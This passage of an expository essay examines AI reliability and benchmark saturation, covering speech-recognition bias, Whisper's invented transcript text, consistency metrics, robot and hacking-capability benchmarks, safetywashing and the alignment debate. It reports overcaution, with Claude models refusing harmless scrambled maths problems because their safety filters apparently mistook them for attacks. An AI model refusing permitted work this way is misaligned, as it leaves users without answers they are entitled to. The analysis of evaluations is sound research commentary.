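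Microsoft's system did best, but its error rates were still 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. These recordings were harder to transcribe than the Switchboard test, and the parity claim concerned only that test, so the figures don't refute it. But they show that a Black customer could learn little from the claim about how well the system would transcribe their speech. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said the same short phrases, so the systems had more trouble with pronunciation and rhythm than with unfamiliar grammar. The recordings of Black and white speakers came from different parts of the country, which may account for some of the gap.

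The obvious remedy is more varied training data. In 2025, Google and Howard University announced a collection of about 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. Specialists had known of the problem long before anyone assembled data on this scale, since Morgan named accents as an unsolved problem in 2002. Poor recognition of accents may be the clearest case of neglect in speech recognition, although the neglect began long before 2016.

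### Words that nobody spoke

OpenAI's Whisper sometimes invents text. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In about 1% of the recordings, it added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or mentioned a made-up medical treatment. Inventions were more common when a speaker paused for a long time, which people with aphasia often do.

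Word error rate, the usual score for transcription, barely rises when a system invents a sentence. Suppose Whisper transcribes 100 recordings of 15 words each and adds a ten-word sentence to one of them. The error rate rises by 10/1,500, or about 0.7 percentage points, the same as if it had misspelt ten names. Readers can often spot a garbled word but may miss an invented sentence because it can read perfectly well.

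In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a tool built on Whisper to write up medical visits, although OpenAI had advised against using the model in high-risk settings. The tool's maker, Nabla, said it knew about the problem and was working on it. Nabla also deleted the original recordings, so doctors could not later check a doubtful sentence against what the patient had said. As with police use of face recognition, users went ahead despite the developer's public warning. Koenecke's study measured only errors in transcripts, so it can't show how often doctors caught them or whether anyone was harmed.

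Later work suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix. Koenecke and colleagues found far fewer invented passages when they reran the worst cases in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the software. In 2025 another group studied the text that Whisper produces from recordings without speech. They traced most of it to three of the 20 attention heads (components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on) in the part of the model that writes the words. Retraining those three heads removed more than 80% of this text and changed the error rate on LibriSpeech by less than 0.1 points. A team that tested Whisper only on LibriSpeech would not have noticed the fault or the improvement.

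### Who assumes that AI works?

Raji and colleagues base their argument on 283 failures from 2012 to 2021, selected from a public list of more than 800 incidents. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as detect criminality from a face. Others had bad data, were used in conditions their makers hadn't planned for, or were advertised with exaggerated claims. Police departments, for instance, bought Amazon's face recognition service with a default confidence threshold of 80%. After the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots in an ACLU test at that setting, Amazon said police should use 95% or 99%. At least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting.

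The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid illustrates the assumption even better. It used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, and staff followed or threw out innocent customers and searched others, including an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy, before or after installing it. The commission banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

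The argument is less convincing when applied to people who write rules. St. Louis's policy, OpenAI's warning and NIST's tests are all based on the expectation that systems will make mistakes, and Raji and colleagues themselves note that US rules for medical devices and the EU's draft AI law did not take performance for granted. In these cases, the people who assumed that a system worked were mostly its day-to-day users, and written warnings did not stop them.

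The 283 cases also can't show how common failure is, because all of them are failures. Raji and colleagues point out that failures are especially visible in health care partly because medicine already has rigorous ways of evaluating products. A field may therefore have many reported failures because people check its products carefully, and a lack of reports may mean that nobody is checking. The Federation of American Scientists suggests requiring police departments that use face recognition to publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests and how many matches are wrong.

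## Reliability tests of language models on saturated benchmarks

People who rely on a program usually need many right answers in a row, which can be rare even when the average score is high. If each answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, k answers in a row are right with probability pᵏ. At 97% accuracy, four in a row are right about 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row about 61%. At 80%, the level at which Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as solved, four in a row are right about 41% of the time.

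Errors are often not independent. Of two programs that score 97%, one might give wrong answers at random 3% of the time, while the other always fails the same three questions in every hundred. A user can catch many of the first program's mistakes by asking again and comparing answers, but the second program will repeat its mistakes every time.

### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google built a test that separates these two kinds of error. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but require the same skill. For one prompt, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

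Each model answered every prompt six times. In the measures below, c is the number of correct answers among the six, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a (zero if b is larger than a).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | c/6 | Chance that one answer is right |
| pass@4 | 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/15 | Chance that at least one of four answers is right |
| pass^4 | C(c, 4)/15 | Chance that all four answers are right |
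| Family pass@4 | 1 − Πⱼ C(6 − cⱼ, 4)/15 | Chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, four for each prompt |
| Family pass^4 | Πⱼ C(cⱼ, 4)/15 | Chance that all 16 answers are right |

The 15 is the number of ways to pick four answers from six, and Πⱼ multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family. Kelly and colleagues average the first three measures over all prompts and the last two over all families. They call the difference between the two family measures the Family Reliability Gap.

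Family pass^4, the strictest measure, falls quickly as a model makes errors. If a model answers each of three prompts correctly all six times and a fourth prompt correctly five times, it gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but its family pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. If it answers the fourth prompt correctly only three times, its family pass^4 is zero.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
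|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on family pass^4. If their errors were independent, their single-attempt scores would give only about 60%, so their errors must cluster. The clustering is clearest in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is almost as likely to get all four answers right as to get at least one right (97.9%). It fails about 2% of the prompts nearly every time and almost never fails the others, so asking it again hardly helps. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six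 times, and the rest from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family of prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. A model can therefore have a skill and still fail on a particular picture or wording, and a test with one prompt per skill could easily miss such failures.

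An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a second judge attributed 72%. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its family pass^4 rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

By the usual standard of human parity, twelve models had already solved this test when it appeared. Their pass@1 was higher than the score of the four people who tried each original prompt without a calculator, whose answers were right 90.8% of the time. The comparison is imprecise, because the people didn't see the variants, and Kelly and colleagues had removed prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody measured how often a person gets all 16 answers right. If people's errors were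 independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so about 21% of the time, although a careful person could do better by checking.

The test also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Bowman criticised tests made from a model's own failures, but the problem is milder here, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts.

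### Reworded and renumbered mathematics

Researchers often test reliability on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, because good models solve nearly all of them. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 of these problems and making 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

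That conclusion was too strong. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in half of those cases. A model that does worse with larger numbers has a weakness in arithmetic, but it hasn't necessarily memorised the original problems. However, the test used only 100 original problems, so it could have missed small drops in the other 12 models.

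Newer models lose little accuracy when a problem is simply reworded, and more when several things change at once. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) also changed the story of each problem while keeping its calculation, for example by replacing a spreading plague with a spreading rumour. They tested 14 models, up to GPT-5.1.

| Change to the GSM8K problems | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
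| Paraphrase | −0.1 points | −0.8 points |
| New story | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| New names and numbers | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| New names and numbers, then a new story | −7.6 | −6.7 |

The larger losses are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Singh and colleagues discarded some versions on which three other models agreed, suspecting that those versions were too easy.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models the same problems in many wordings. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as written, but only 38.2% in every wording. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 94.8% to 38.0%. Much of this drop comes from the number of wordings a model had to get right. The researchers used about 20 rewordings per problem on average across three benchmarks, and a model that answers each wording correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 20 right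 only 36% of the time. Some of the rewordings also removed content or added ambiguity, and only another language model checked that the answer stayed the same. The result still shows that a score from one wording is a poor guide to consistency, but it doesn't show that these models fail most reworded problems.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They reversed words or wrote the text in a zigzag, and told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about 50% for some open models. Accuracy fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. If so, a safety measure made the model less reliable on harmless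 questions.

Some failures don't appear on a benchmark where every question has an answer. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used. The stronger of the four models handled rewording and typing errors well. But all four often calculated an answer to questions based on an impossible premise, and did much worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. These models were older or small, so the result may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

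In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that leading models still failed on simple problems, including elementary word problems. The corrections matter because these benchmarks, like ImageNet, had some wrong answers in their keys, which makes it easy to blame a model's last few errors on the benchmark.

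This weakness is now much smaller. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got whole families of mathematical and rule-following prompts right 98.3% of the time, although the prompts had been chosen to make earlier models fail. For the best models, the sufficiency prediction now fits these tasks fairly well, and reading pictures is the larger problem.

### One test, two scores

Whether a model has "solved" a benchmark can depend on the software used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart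 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The 100% score measures the model and the adapted setup together. Testing this way is legitimate, since customers also use models inside other software and a company can reasonably show what its model does in good conditions. But on the standard setup, which both models took, GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79% according to another post by Mowshowitz. Even rankings, which were stable for image classifiers, can mislead when the test conditions differ between models.

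Reliability also depends on how much the model reasons. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 was 92.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 74.3% at its lowest. Customers who choose the cheaper setting therefore get a much less reliable product, even though it has the same name.

### Robots and the 50% standard

Benchmarks for robots that handle objects also saturate quickly. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combines 395,092 trials from four simulated benchmarks to rate 44 control programs and 212 tasks on one scale, like the Elo scale in chess. A program rated m has odds of 10^((m − b)/400) of succeeding at a task rated b, adjusted for how well that program suits the benchmark.

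| Benchmark | Released | Months until saturated |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 12 at most |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | May 2024 | 7 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | May 2024 | 21 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, fixed scenes | June 2025 | Already saturated |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | About 14 (forecast) |

The replacement benchmarks are much harder. RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo require two robot arms instead of one, and Yang and colleagues estimate that RoboDojo's median task is about 1,200 times as difficult as LIBERO's. The best of the 44 programs averaged 42% on RoboDojo in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 65% for Claude Fable 5.2, a general language model.

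Yang and colleagues call a benchmark "saturated" when the best program can expect a score of at least 50% on nine tenths of the tasks, and on some benchmarks a failed attempt earns part of the score. This weak standard makes sense for comparing programs. But a robot that puts a bowl away successfully half the time would manage four bowls in a row only about 6% of the time, which is too unreliable for use in a kitchen.

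The newer benchmarks test for distribution shift, an important failure that the old ones missed. Randomising the scene made all 69 tasks harder, and on RoboTwin 2.0 it typically cut an expected score of 50% to 8%. One program succeeded in 97% of LIBERO trials yet ranked only 38th of 44 in general ability. Including randomised scenes in the later benchmarks made such specialisation less rewarding, as the redirection prediction would suggest. All these tests are simulations, though, and a real kitchen may differ from them in ways the randomisation doesn't cover.

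### When tests of dangerous abilities saturate

Developers also test whether models could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks. Many have promised stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. The tests are usually easier than what the threshold requires, so a low score suggests the model hasn't crossed it. A model that solves 8 of 40 simple hacking puzzles almost certainly can't break into a well-defended company.

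A perfect benchmark score is limited evidence of what a model can do. Two models might both solve all 40 puzzles in a benchmark even though only one could carry out a real attack. The developer then has to restrict both, release both at some risk, or find a harder test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how saturated benchmarks become less useful in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

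Public hacking tests were saturated by late 2025, according to David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin. He said in an interview that the company's AI agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks, and called the tests "totally saturated" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin sells attack testing, so it gains if people distrust public tests. US agencies had until August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models, which could keep harder tests out of training data but would also prevent outsiders from checking the tests.

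A model can be too unreliable for customers, who need every answer to be right, and still be dangerous, because an attacker who can retry without being noticed needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. Developers therefore need to know how often a model succeeds at least once in many attempts, rather than rely on a low average success rate.

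Saturated benchmarks may still provide some useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* predicted how newer models would do on harder questions, using only their correct solutions to questions that the best earlier models all got right. An AI judge compared these solutions in pairs, and the predictions were based on its verdicts. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. For hacking tasks, the predictions depended heavily on the models' reasoning and tool use, and companies don't always let outsiders see that reasoning.

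The method also failed when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. In a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a model above the threshold would appear to be below it. The method works less well when new models differ from old ones, which is when regulators most need a warning.

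### Safety scores that follow general ability

Scores on a safety benchmark can improve without anyone working on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored many language models on general ability, using the weighted combination of ordinary benchmark results that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely the ranking by general ability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

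Scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlated closely with models' general capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model for commercial reasons and present the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Other problems did not improve with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely a benchmark's scores correlate with general capabilities and concentrate on problems that general progress won't fix.

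A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general ability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the reason. The correlation can help show where safety needs special effort. Where safety rises with ability, the sufficiency prediction may hold, and specialists can work on something else. Neglect is a greater danger where safety doesn't rise with ability, especially if a company's average over many safety tests hides the ones that are getting worse.

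In Humanity's First Exam, larger models were usually more reliable than smaller ones from the same company. However, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat the larger Gemini 4 Carbon by five points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points through refusals alone.

### What people mean by solving alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so they can disagree about whether it is nearly solved even when they agree about how today's models behave.

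In the essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that solving alignment would mean developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long term. Such a guarantee has to cover untested situations, so it is closer to the proof that checkers is a draw than to a benchmark score.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, used a lower standard in the November 2025 post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* The post's claim is mainly about intent, that models already largely try to do what people ask. A model can meet this standard and still make mistakes or help a user with bad intentions.

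Evan Hubinger of Anthropic disagreed that month in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger accepted that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argued that the hardest parts of the problem are still to come. Developers will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and they will need to know that good behaviour in training will carry over to different situations, which is a concern about distribution shift. If Hubinger is right, good behaviour today doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, just as a high score on familiar photographs doesn't guarantee a high score on unfamiliar ones.

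In January 2026, Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, chose a title that falls between the two, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. He has argued since 2022 that people don't have to solve the whole problem themselves, but need to build an AI system that can do alignment research well and whose work they can trust. On this view, the problem could look solvable long before anyone could offer Altman's guarantee. The main difficulty is checking the system's work, because a subtly wrong solution might convince the people approving it.

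None of these specialists declared the whole problem solved, and the two at Anthropic said in the titles of their pieces that it wasn't. Under the theory of closure, the risk would lie instead with managers and customers who hear that current models behave well and conclude that the harder question is settled. Effort can also fall without a declaration. In 2023 OpenAI gave a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, when both leaders left, though nobody suggested that the work was done.

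### Harder tests or stricter ones

Replacing a benchmark quickly keeps people working on a task, but usually on its hardest parts, and the public no longer sees the old mistakes. Kelly and colleagues write that few leading benchmarks measure whether a model stays consistent when a task is repeated or reworded, and say they know of none that measures both on simple tasks with text and pictures.

Reliability has still improved. Family pass^4 rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for its successor, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These gains can't be a response to Humanity's First Exam, because the models already existed when Google published it. They might come from general progress or from private reliability work. Kelly and colleagues also cite research showing that the consistency of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, has improved more slowly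 than their accuracy.

The rapid replacement of saturated benchmarks seems to have shifted public attention from reliability to harder problems without stopping progress on reliability. Competition explains much of this shift, because a company gains more publicity from solving a problem no model could solve before than from cutting an error rate from 3% to 1%. It would have that incentive even if nobody had called the older test solved.

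Stricter scoring is an alternative to writing harder questions. The top five models in Humanity's First Exam are only 2.2 points apart on single attempts, too close for most buyers to care about, but 11.9 points apart when all 16 answers must be right. Developers could score many old benchmarks the same way, using a few checked variants of each question and more computing time. This should cost less than writing a new exam that experts find hard.
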